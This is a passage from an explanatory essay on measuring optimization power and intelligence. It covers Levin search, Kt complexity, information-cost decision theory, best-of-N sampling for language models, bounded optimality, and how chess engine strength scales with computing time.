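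The correction requires knowing the chance of success, which takes more runs to estimate when success is rarer. A million runs would probably not distinguish a program that succeeds once in a billion runs from one that never succeeds. *The Value of a Prompt* rejects Achille and Soatto's measure for its own purposes for this reason, since a language model may reach an answer only by an exponentially rare line of reasoning.

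## Levin search, which trades program length against running time

Bits of optimization measure how rare a result is, and some very rare results take almost no work. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting as Toby, compared alternating digits with a song in an MP3 file. The excess score doesn't help with his example, because the digits count for 9,999,999 bits and the score subtracts only 23 for the ten million steps of printing them.

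In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Ord added the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Suppose only two strings of ten million binary digits encode the shortest trip, one for each direction. Producing either string also counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one.

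The commenter who compared subtraction with logical formulas under *How to measure optimisation power* had the same worry. In the subtraction task, the solver is given x and z and has to find y such that x + y = z. In the logic task, x is a formula, and y lists which of its variables to make true so that the formula holds. If y has 1,000 binary digits and only one value works, each task is worth 1,000 bits. The commenter objected that this makes a calculator program as powerful as a machine that could solve every problem whose answers are quick to check.

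Yudkowsky replied to Ord that the digits look easy because people see a short program for them. Such a program comes early in a list of all possible programs, so it is easy to find, however rare its output is. He thought people should build a measure of impressiveness out of optimization rather than expect bits to measure it directly. *Measuring Optimization Power* extends this to many problems at once. Someone who sees an obvious program that solves all of them will find the solutions no more impressive than writing the program.

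Yudkowsky therefore suggested asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches a given space. He thought there was no absolute scale for this except random selection. A method that Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, described in a very short paper in 1973 comes close to providing one. (He is not the biologist Levin who helped to score the flatworm.)

### Running every program at once

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which will solve a problem faster, you can run both at half speed and stop when either has an answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone, which is often worthwhile. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, choosing wrongly between following one branch of a search tree to its end and exploring all branches level by level can slow a search by a factor of 10,000 or more.

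Levin search divides its running time among all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't get equal shares, and a program of length l bits gets a share of 2^(−l). The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. For example, if 01 is a program, no other program may start with 01, so it uses up a quarter of all possible strings.

Sheffield explains the method in a blog post on factoring whole numbers. Nobody knows whether a fast method for factoring exists, but checking an answer is easy, because a computer can multiply the proposed factors and test whether they are prime. In the version in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the search works in phases:

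1. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits. A program of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps, which have to cover the checking of its output as well.
2. If an output passes the check, stop.
3. Otherwise go on to phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Most of these programs are nonsense, and some never stop. The step limits keep a program that runs forever from blocking the rest.

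Because the shares add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and the phases up to and including i together take fewer than 2^(i+1). A program of l bits that needs t steps succeeds in the first phase i where 2^(i−l) is at least t, which is phase l + log2 t, rounded up. The search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps, or fewer than 2 × 2^l × t if t is a power of two.

### One bit for one doubling

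The logarithm of 2^l × t is l + log2 t. The smallest value of this sum is the Levin complexity of an object x:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [ l(p) + log2 t(p) ]

Levin search finds x after about 2^Kt(x) steps. Suppose two programs solve the same problem.

| Program | Length | Steps | Length + log2 steps | Search finds it within | At a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
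| Short and slow | 30 bits | 2^20 | 50 | 2^51 steps | 26 days |
| Long and fast | 45 bits | 8 | 48 | 2^49 steps | 6.5 days |

The long program is 15 bits longer but runs 2^17 times faster, so the search finds it about four times sooner. If no other program does better, Kt is 48.

One extra bit of program length thus increases the total search time as much as doubling the running time does. Suppose someone types programs by flipping coins. An extra bit halves the chance of typing the right program, so it doubles the average number of attempts. Doubling the running time makes each attempt take twice as long, which has the same effect on the total. Achille and Soatto's measure applies the same principle by dividing running time by the probability of success.

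In random search, as in Levin search, R steps count for log2 R bits, but random search samples answers while Levin search samples programs. This makes no difference when the answer has no pattern, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain essentially the whole answer. The difference can be enormous when the answer has a pattern, because a much shorter program may print it.

A program that prints "01" five million times might take 50 bits, plus 23 for the number. It runs for about ten million steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that adds another 23. Kt is therefore about 100, so Levin search needs about 2^100 steps, while random search needs about 2^9,999,999 tries. Levin search still takes as many steps as exhaustive search of the example space, but the rating is much closer to how hard the task seems.

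The song would get a higher rating than the alternating digits, as Ord thought it should. Ten million bits hold about 80 seconds of music at a common MP3 quality. A program that outputs the song has to contain or compute a tune, the sound of the instruments and the file format, which probably takes thousands of bits at least.

Writing down a trip through half a million cities takes about ten million binary digits, at 19 per city. A standard exact method solves the travelling salesman problem for n cities in about n² × 2^n steps, so the shortest trip has a Kt of at most about half a million, given the distances between the cities. That bound is thousands of times the Kt of the alternating digits, although both strings are worth 9,999,999 bits of optimization.

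Levin's measure, which adds program length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the running time, also distinguishes subtraction from logic problems. Subtracting 1,000-digit numbers might take a 50-bit program and 1,000 steps, for a total of about 60. Trying every true/false assignment to a formula's 1,000 variables takes up to 2^1000 steps, for a total of just over 1,000. A faster program could lower the total if the formula has structure it can exploit.

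### Charging for built-in knowledge

The excess score accounts for the steps a system takes but not for what its designers put into it. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. This gives him far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. If the password has ten random characters from an alphabet of 64, typing it correctly is worth 60 bits and takes a few steps, so the excess is nearly 60. A program that types the password has to contain it, which adds 60 bits to the program's length. Subtracting those bits removes the idiot's advantage.

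We can count the resources of the four example systems in the same way, but we have to guess the lengths of their programs. Suppose Searcher B needs one bit of program for each bit of its 35-bit head start, and Fixed Rule needs one for each of its 3 bits. Searcher A needs instructions to split the candidates and keep the best halves, and we can assume these take 10 bits. All lengths are in addition to the program for Random Search.

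| System | Excess score | Extra program length | Excess minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Random Search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed Rule | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Searcher B | 15 | 35 | −20 |

Searcher B drops to last place. Levin search would take about 2^75 steps to reach 55 bits using Searcher B, but only 2^55 using Random Search, not counting the part of the program that all four share.

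The excess score is the number of extra program bits a searcher can have before random search becomes a more efficient way to get the same result. If Searcher B's knowledge fitted into fewer than 15 bits, perhaps because it was one general rule and not a list of facts, Searcher B would still be more efficient than Random Search.

This penalty assumes that somebody has to find the knowledge by guessing. A designer who understands the problem might write those 35 bits in an afternoon, and a user who already has the program has no reason to care about its length.

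### The difficulty of a problem

In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter use the same sum to define the difficulty of a problem. It is the smallest value of l(p) + log2 t(p) over all programs p that print the answer together with a certificate, which is a proof that a computer can check quickly. They note that this equals Kt of the solution, given the problem.

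One example is the problem of finding where 3x² + x is largest for x between −1 and 1, to within a thousandth. The answer is 1. A solution must include a certificate that the answer is correct, because otherwise a program that just prints 1 would count as a solution, and every problem with a short answer would be easy. The certificate has to show that the slope is zero only at −1/6, so the maximum is either there or at one of the ends. It then has to compare the values at those points, which are −1/12 at −1/6, 2 at −1 and 4 at 1.

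Alpcan and colleagues justify the exchange rate by comparing two ways to solve such a problem. A program can try all 2,000 points that are a thousandth apart, which takes 11 doublings of running time, or its author can store the answer in the program, which typically takes 11 bits. With ten variables, the search would take 110 doublings and the stored answer 110 bits. Similarly, storing an m-bit certificate adds m bits to the program, while trying all strings up to that length takes about m doublings, plus a little for checking them.

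Most problems also have solvers in between, with some knowledge of the problem in their code and a moderate running time. The difficulty depends on the best of these. If a whole class of problems has a proven method, the difficulty of any problem in the class is at most about the base-2 logarithm of the method's running time, plus a fixed amount for the method and its proof.

This grades problems, and a score for solvers needs another step. We could subtract log2 R from the difficulty of the problem that a system solved, which would set the zero at Levin search instead of random search. But the system's own program is one of those in the minimum, so its score can't exceed the length of that program. If we subtract the program's length as well, nothing can score above zero. The best possible program for a problem scores exactly zero, whether the problem is trivial or took mathematicians a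 century. (Searcher A got 10 points above because that calculation credited it with the rarity of its result, which overstates the difficulty of a problem that splits in two.)

Kt therefore seems better for grading problems than for grading systems. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, for example, ordered the environments in their anytime test by a variant of Kt. Alpcan and colleagues point out that their definition ignores computing resources other than time, which matters for parallel computers, and that practical ways of estimating difficulty still have to be developed.

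### Very large factors

Levin search is about 2^l times slower than the program it finds, where l is the program's length in bits. An eight-character program has 64 bits, so at a billion steps a second the search would take about 585 years for every step the program needs. Sheffield allocates time by a program's position in an alphabetical list instead of its length, and gets a factor of about 2^(2^1000) for a few lines of code, which he calls "only very technically a constant". *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) also attributes the method's limited practical use to the size of the factor.

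The factor is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with the problem, so for very large problems the running time of Levin search grows at the same rate as that of the best program. Levin search is therefore a good test case for return per doubling. Suppose Searcher A's program has 60 bits, and consider a version of Levin search that keeps the best candidate so far. It would need 2^60 times as many steps to match Searcher A's results, so its curve would eventually rise by two bits per doubling, as Searcher A's does. But it would need 2^110 steps to reach the 100-bit ceiling, while Random Search needs 2^100. A measure based only on return per doubling would rank Levin search above Random Search, although Random Search is ahead at every budget until both reach the ceiling.

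Usable versions of Levin search restrict the list of programs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that such versions solved small machine-learning problems that traditional methods couldn't. *The New AI* describes a version that learns from its successes. When a program solves a problem, the search raises that program's probability, which gives it a larger share of the time on the next problem. Raising a program's probability from 2^(−30) to 2^(−10) has the same effect as making it 20 bits shorter, so its effective length depends on what the system has solved before.

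### The choice of programming language

Program length depends on the language. Any general-purpose language can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing languages changes Kt by at most about the length of the interpreter plus the logarithm of the slowdown. For example, a 5,000-bit interpreter that makes programs ten times slower raises Kt by at most about 5,003. Alpcan and colleagues cite theorems of this kind as a reason to treat the choice of language as unimportant.

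Ignoring the choice of language is reasonable for large differences in Kt, such as the gap between 100 for the alternating digits and ten million for a string without any pattern, but not for small ones, such as the gap between 48 and 50 in the example of the two programs. Someone could also design a language in which a one-bit command prints a particular song of ten million bits, which would give the song a Kt of about 24, nearly all of it from the time it takes to print. Comparisons are only fair if everyone agrees on the language before looking at the results.

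### Answers that nobody can check quickly

Levin search also needs a fast way to check each output. If it is searching for a solution to a logical formula that has none, no output passes the check and the search runs forever. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* lists other cases that don't fit Levin search, such as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

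In a 2001 paper, Marcus Hutter proposed an algorithm that adds the time spent finding a program to the running time, instead of multiplying the running time by it. The algorithm searches all possible proofs for those showing that a program always solves the problem within a stated time. It computes the time limits of the programs found so far and runs the one with the lowest limit. According to Sheffield, under somewhat stronger assumptions it takes about 4t + c steps, where t is the best provable time limit and c is a constant. *The New AI* prefers added constants to multiplied ones, but warns that either kind can make a universal search infeasible.

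When a task involves chance, a single success proves little, so *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* has the search run each program several times within its allotted steps, until there is enough evidence that it works.

*Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) extends the idea to learning from data, where the quality of an answer can be estimated but not checked exactly. Given n examples, its universal learner takes the first log n programs in a list of all programs, trains each on 99% of the examples for a limited time, tests them on the remaining 1%, and keeps the best. With enough data, it does almost as well as the best learning algorithm with the same time limit. Nakkiran notes that the algorithms it is compared with include fine-tuning GPT-3's exact parameters on the data and any non-quantum method that someone may discover in 2035.

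The requirement of enough data is extreme. With a million examples, the learner tries about 14 programs. It needs about 10^434 examples to reach the thousandth program in the list.

The universal learner doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. For any amount of data, there is some problem on which it does badly. But if the problem stays the same while the data grow, the learner eventually catches up with any rival that a computer could run. Nakkiran notes that this simple and useless algorithm already has the best possible long-run rate of improvement, so he asks how else researchers should measure progress in learning algorithms. Any measure that ignores constant factors has this problem, and in practice constant factors account for most of the difference between systems.

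### Intelligence as the cost of matching a behaviour

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a definition of intelligence that uses the rate at which Levin search trades program length against running time. It starts from an agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything it has done and observed. She wanted to know whether an observer could tell from the policy alone that an agent pursues goals. Checking whether the policy is the best possible one for some goal doesn't settle this, because every policy is perfect for the goal of acting exactly as that policy does.

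Kosoy's solution is to penalize complicated goals. Her complexity measure C combines a program's length, the time and memory it uses while acting, and the time and memory used to prepare it beforehand. C uses the logarithms of the times, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. The user of the measure can choose the weight of each component.

A policy has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal and a set of beliefs about the world for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

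C(policy) ≥ C(goal) + cost of the beliefs + g

The beliefs take more bits to specify the further they are from a default that favours simple worlds. Suppose a goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the beliefs take 200. If the lowest complexity of any policy that does as well as the agent's is 5,000, then g is at least 3,800. With the contrived goal, describing the goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is about zero.

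A commenter replied that a short wrapper can turn any goal of this contrived kind into the policy that fulfils it, so a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed about contrived goals but said that other goals can be simple to state and still need a very complex policy. Winning at chess is probably one of them.

Kosoy pointed out that if the goal and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's bits of optimization with a different baseline. The baseline draws policies at random, with probability 2^(−C) for a policy of complexity C, instead of treating all outcomes as equally likely. A policy that prints alternating digits is quite likely under this baseline, so it earns few bits, as Ord wanted.

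She also compared g with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Changing the programming language alters the version of g that ignores computing resources by only a constant, but it can change Legg and Hutter's scores radically. In some languages, the agent with the highest possible score takes the same action forever, because every other action is too likely to lead to an inescapable hell.

But g doesn't measure efficiency. It depends on what an agent does and on the program that could do as well with the fewest resources, not on the agent's own program. Two machines that behave identically get the same g, even if one takes a million times as many steps or contains a lot of useless code. Kosoy also left open how much computation it would take to calculate g for a given policy, even with a full description of the policy.

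## Ortega and Braun's charge for information processing

Armstrong's complaint, that bits of optimization don't show how much better one result is than another, doesn't apply to utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, used utility to measure achievement and bits to measure cost. They also subtracted the cost instead of dividing by it:

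net value = Σ p(x) · U(x) − λ · Σ p(x) · log2[p(x) / p0(x)]

Both sums run over all the options x.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U(x) | the utility of option x |
| p0(x) | the default, or how likely the system is to pick x before it has thought about it |
| p(x) | how likely it is to pick x afterwards |
| λ | the price of one bit, in units of utility |

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the information distance between the chosen behaviour and the default, in bits. It is zero for a system that sticks to its default, and it grows as the system concentrates on options that the default would rarely pick. Ortega and Braun write the price as 1/β, where a larger β stands for more resources. The behaviour with the highest net value is

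p(x) = p0(x) · 2^(U(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing down possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were beforehand, that it is higher when they were less probable, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a multiple of the logarithm of that probability satisfies these assumptions. Narrowing a thousand equally likely options to 250 therefore costs twice as much as narrowing them to 500.

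The energy needed to fix one bit depends on the machinery. A piston that squeezes a single gas molecule into half of its box fixes one bit, namely which half the molecule is in. At room temperature this takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules. Turning a train to face north also fixes one bit but takes far more energy.

### An antelope with two ways out

Ortega and Braun mention an antelope that would be eaten before it had considered every escape path. Suppose it has only two paths, one to open ground (utility 1) and one to a dead end (utility 0), and by default picks each with equal probability.

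| Price per bit | Net value of always taking the open path | Net value of the default | Best probability of taking the open path | Net value of the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 94% | 0.77 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 59% | 0.54 |

When λ = 0.25, 2^(U/λ) is 2^4 = 16 for the open path and 1 for the dead end, so the best probability of taking the open path is 16/17. This behaviour is 0.68 bits from the default, which brings a charge of 0.17. Complete certainty would take a whole bit and raise the charge to 0.25, and the extra 0.08 is more than the last 6% is worth. When λ = 2, the odds are only 1.41 to 1, and the antelope barely departs from its default. As λ falls to zero, the best behaviour approaches that of a perfectly rational agent, and as λ rises without limit, it approaches the default.

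The antelope doesn't have to calculate any of this. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that inspects options at random until one passes a test, which better options pass more often. If the open path always passes and the dead end passes one time in 16, the antelope takes the open path with probability 16/17.

This also avoids a regress. An agent that tried to work out how much thinking a decision was worth would have to think about that too, and that problem is typically harder than the decision itself. Ortega and Braun therefore assume that the agent can't reason about its own limits. It searches until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and cost.

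### The best of N draws

Ortega and colleagues also express the charge in terms of random search. If a random draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a target, a searcher needs a thousand draws on average, and the information distance is log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. This is the same quantity as Yudkowsky's B for that target, but counted as resources spent instead of optimization achieved.

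Random Search has no fixed target and keeps the best of N draws. To find its distance from the default, give every outcome a rank u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at rank u is N · u^(N−1). At the very top, this is N times the default density, which would give log2 N bits. Lower ranks gain less, and averaging over all of them takes off up to 1.44 bits:

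distance = log2 N − 1.44 × (N − 1)/N

| Draws | Information distance | Average bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 1,024 | 8.56 | 10.83 |
| 2,048 | 9.56 | 11.83 |

Once N is large, each doubling of N adds one bit to both columns. The second column is higher because it includes luck. Someone who guesses once follows the default, so the distance is zero.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers on language models had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because repeated draws of the same outcome add nothing. With two equally likely outcomes, the distance cannot exceed one bit, even after 1,024 draws. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely, as they are when Random Search makes a million tries among 2^100 candidates.

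Language-model developers use the same method. They sample several answers from a model, rank them with a reward function and keep the best. They also train models to maximize expected reward minus a constant times the distance from the original model, which is Ortega and Braun's formula. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two approaches by matching, for example, a 10-bit limit on that distance with the best of 2^10 draws. Here, though, the charge serves to preserve a model's abilities. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small distance helps a model keep its earlier abilities, so developers would want the charge even if computing were free.

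### What the charge leaves out

Ortega and Braun also consider drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest number. The numbers run from 1 to 10 and average about 5. If each draw subtracts 0.02 from the result, it is best to stop after about 35 draws, when the highest number so far averages about 9.3 and another draw would raise that average by less than 0.02.

This cost grows with the number of draws, whereas the information charge grows with the number of doublings. At the urn's price, a million draws cost 20,000 and a trillion cost a million times as much, while the information charge only doubles, from about 19 bits to about 38. The information charge suits someone who wants to compare searches of very different sizes, but not someone who has to pay for the computation. Ortega and Braun left it to future work to connect their costs with the time and memory that algorithms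 use.

The charge also depends only on behaviour, so a better method doesn't reduce it. Searcher A gets 40 bits from 2^20 steps, and its distance from the default is about 40 bits, the same charge a random search would incur after roughly a trillion steps or more. We could put the searcher's knowledge into the default, as Ortega and colleagues do, but then the charge is zero for an agent that already knows the best option, such as the village idiot with the bank password. Levin's measure would charge him 60 bits for the password.

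### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian's 1995 proposal takes into account the actual computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they point out that a chess program could find the right move by searching every line to the end, but might take 10^50 times too long. No program can therefore meet a standard of rationality based only on the quality of its moves, because a program that searches for that long loses on time.

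They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, given the environments the agent will face and a utility function its designer has chosen. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only 2^67,108,864 programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess games against grandmasters, although nobody knows which. The designer does the optimizing in advance, so the agent doesn't have to reason about its own reasoning.

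In simple cases, Russell and Subramanian could prove which program is best. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can read addresses with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter arrives after 6 seconds, the best program uses the second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value by 0.05, the best program uses the third, which is worth 0.35 after the deduction for time. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure would also be best under the 6-second deadline.

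Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce a given behaviour, so they narrow the choice by assuming that the mind makes the best use of its limited computing resources. This assumption can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. For example, someone who rounds prices while adding up a shopping bill makes errors, but rounding may be the best strategy if the exact total is worth less than the effort of finding it.

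Which system ranks highest can depend on the charge for computation. Suppose a bit of optimization is worth 1 and the charge for each doubling of the steps is 1, so the net value is the excess score. If each example system stops where its net value is highest, Searcher A runs for 50 doublings, reaches the 100-bit ceiling and nets 50. Searcher B gains only half a bit per doubling, so it stops after one step and nets 35. If the charge is 1.5 per doubling instead, Searcher A nets 25 and Searcher B still nets 35. Searcher B ranks higher whenever the charge is above 1.3.

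### An optimum without a score

Subtracting a charge for information processing determines when a system should stop. The ratio score is often highest for a system that stops almost immediately. With subtraction, the antelope should think until the charge for another bit exceeds the gain from it. The mail sorter also has a best program, and we can measure how far any other program falls short of it.

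This requires a known utility scale and a price. Multiplying every utility by 5 has the same effect as dividing the price by 5. If escaping were worth 5 instead of 1, the antelope with the high price would take the open path 85% of the time instead of 59%. An observer who didn't know the stakes had risen would conclude that the antelope had become a better thinker.

That makes it hard to turn the theory into an intelligence score. Ortega and colleagues call the inverse of the price the degree of rationality, which one might estimate from agents' choices and use to rank them. But the estimate depends on the assumed utilities, and an agent could score high by making an enormous number of random draws on a fast machine.

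Bounded optimality has the opposite problem because it already takes the machine into account. The best possible chess program for an 8-megabyte computer could lose every game to a mediocre program in a data centre, yet only the first would be optimal under the definition. We also can't score programs by their distance from the optimum, because nobody knows how good the best program is for a problem as hard as chess.

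### Paying with observations

Observations are also a resource. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd showed how much they can help reduce a system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state in bits. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because a flipped switch is still equally likely to be on or off. If it looks first and flips the switch only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, so one observed bit has removed one bit of entropy.

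They proved that this is the best possible rate. Each bit a controller observes lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing. If the controller could force the switch off whatever its position, it wouldn't need to observe the switch. In a chaotic system where small uncertainties double at every step, a controller that can't damp the chaos must observe at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. The proof covers the simplest kind of control. A longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves controllers with memory or learning to future work.

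In *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether a similar limit holds for optimization. He conjectured that n observed bits add at most n bits of optimization. Unlike Yudkowsky, he measured optimization by giving a system a random goal, letting it act, and counting how many bits someone could learn about the goal by looking at the outcome. A system that can steer the world into whichever of 1,024 outcomes its goal demands has 10 bits.

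Wentworth then refuted his own conjecture with a counterexample that built on a commenter's attempts. A register stores a million-bit message if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise reads zero. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, and so controls about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has observed the password controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add a million bits of optimization.

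The same construction works with a one-bit password. A guesser gets the message through half the time and so controls about half a million bits. Observing the password adds the other half million, and a longer message would add more, so there is no fixed limit on how much optimization one observed bit can add. Wentworth suggested that each observed bit may at most roughly double the optimization, but the switch example breaks a strict doubling rule, because one observed bit raised the total from zero to one.

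None of this contradicts Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how predictable the outcome is. A locked register that almost always reads zero is already very predictable. Entropy doesn't measure the choice of outcomes that the password gives the sender.

In the 2023 blog post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr_s looked for information requirements beyond the password itself. The password is useful only to someone who knows how the lock works, and only if the lock already exists. The post models the world as a string of bits that changes according to a list of instructions, each specifying the positions of the bits it affects. In a world of about a million bits, a position takes 20 bits to write down. An instruction that moves one message bit if the password matches specifies four positions, so it takes 80 bits. Writing a lock for a 1,000-bit message therefore takes 80,000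 bits, far more than the lock's owner gains.

But the instructions are repetitive. A single rule that moves the whole message if the password matches takes only about 90 bits, and dr_s thinks real laws of nature give people leverage in the same way, because they are the same everywhere. Unknown instructions also make a plan less reliable, since each one may scramble a bit the plan depends on, and the number of reliable bits decays exponentially.

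Commenters disagreed about who deserves credit for the optimization. One argued that a stolen password to an online game account is valuable only because of what the thief already knows about the game, so that knowledge should count among the resources spent. Another thought a switch that sends the world down one of two paths gives its user one bit of optimization, however elaborate the paths are, because whoever built the switch did the rest of the optimization.

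## Chess programs given more computing time

The performance curves of the four example systems are invented, but testers can measure real ones for chess programs. A tester can give a program any amount of time per move, count the positions it examines, and see how its results change.

A chess program looks ahead from the current position by considering its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on, and estimates who is winning in each position it reaches. A ply is one move by one player. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four plies ahead would produce 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead would produce a million. Because each extra ply multiplies the work, doubling the time lets a program look only slightly further ahead.

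### Rating points and bits

Chess organisations express a player's strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Elo is a logarithmic scale, like bits. A player with a 120-point lead scores about two points for every one the opponent gets, and a player with a 400-point lead scores ten for every one, or 91% of the total. Each additional 120 points therefore roughly doubles the score ratio. A contributor named Kaufman pointed this out in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, and bet that doubling a program's speed comes close to doubling its score ratio.

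But a rating compares a player with opponents, while B measures how rarely the baseline would match a result, so a rating doesn't measure bits of optimization. Two equally strong grandmasters have the same rating, although someone who moved at random would almost never match either of them. The zero of the rating scale is also arbitrary, as it is for utility, so dividing a rating by the number of positions examined gives a meaningless score.

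Rating gaps also depend on the opponents. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and that measuring small differences typically takes tens of thousands of games. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports that Stockfish 13 is 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 when its developers test versions against each other, but only 379 points ahead on a list that covers many programs.

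The measured rating gap also depends on the opening positions. In test results on the Stockfish project's page *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points in games of about a minute per player from one set of openings, and by 72 from another. With the second set, 62% of the game pairs were tied, against 15% with the first. Draws pull every score towards one half, so two very strong programs can have similar ratings even if one almost never loses to the other.

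### Searching deeper and longer

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson had copies of his chess machine Belle play twenty-game matches in which one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. The three-ply copy scored 4 of the 20 points against the four-ply copy, a gap of 241 rating points. The four-ply copy scored 5.5 points against the five-ply copy, a gap of 168. These estimates are rough, since reversing the result of one game would have changed the first gap to 191 or 301.

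Thompson then had versions of the program searching four to nine plies deep all play one another. Ratings rose steadily with depth up to about 2000 points and more slowly after that. He later recalled a gain of about 100 points for each doubling of speed. If an extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, or about 2.5 doublings, this comes to about 250 points per ply.

In 2013, Diogo Ferreira revisited the relation between search depth and playing strength, starting from the question of how deep a grandmaster thinks. He noted that a player's thinking involves more than depth and calculation.

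Depth is a poor unit of resources, though, because the computation needed to search each extra ply has changed. Modern programs skip most unpromising moves. From the starting position, Stockfish 9 examines 208 million positions to reach a depth of 30 plies, while Stockfish 17 examines 6 million. A contributor to the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* estimated that an extra ply is now worth only about 50 points, but often less than doubles the search time.

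Later tests therefore varied the time or the number of positions. The table gives the gain per doubling for small and larger budgets. The Komodo figures come from the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, and the Stockfish figures are averages over three doublings, calculated from match results on *Useful data*.

| Program | Smaller budget | Points per doubling | Larger budget | Points per doubling |
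|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move | 303 | 2 to 4 million positions per move | 79 |
| Komodo | 0.5 to 1 second per move | 107 | 2 to 4 seconds per move | 81 |
| Stockfish, older test | 10 to 80 seconds per game | 131 | 1 to 8 minutes per game | 73 |
| Stockfish 14 | 10 to 80 seconds per game | 61 | 1 to 8 minutes per game | 39 |

The Houdini test covered eleven successive doublings of computing time, and each added less playing strength than the one before. The Stockfish 14 row comes from the newest of these tests, in which the developers kept Stockfish 17 at a fixed time and gave Stockfish 14 increasing amounts. In the short games, Stockfish 14 went from 165 points behind to 18 points ahead when it had eight times as much time.

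In the thread with the Komodo figures, the gain for a program called Gaviota fell at first but then settled at about 125 points per doubling.

The gain shrinks partly because a longer search changes the program's choice of move less often. In an experiment with the program Crafty, published in 2005, the chance that searching one ply deeper would find a new best move fell exponentially with depth. The other reason is that no program can play better than perfectly. Contributors to *Doubling of time control*, another forum thread, extrapolated Komodo's gains and estimated that the gains would reach zero at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, where every game between two copies would be a draw.

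That ceiling applies to Komodo's way of judging positions and may be well below the ceiling for chess. In 2021, Stockfish 14 was rated 3745 on a list for fast games, and Stockfish 17 has since beaten it easily.

Time is only one of a chess program's inputs, and we can measure the return on each, as Hanson wanted. In an older Stockfish test, eight times as much time added 218 points in games of about a minute, while running on eight processor threads for the same time added 179. Memory mattered much less. Stockfish 15.1 lost 48 points when its memory for storing positions was cut from 64 megabytes to 1 megabyte, or 8 points per halving.

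A resource can also help some programs more than others. Tables that list the correct result of every endgame with up to six pieces added about 15 rating points to Stockfish 6 through 11, but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15, which is better at judging positions on its own.

### Other fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern in five fields. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the Thompson who built Belle.) They collected data on how well systems performed and how much computing power they used, then fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

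| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Gain per doubling | Share of variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 73 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 74 | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33°F | 0.10°F | 94% |
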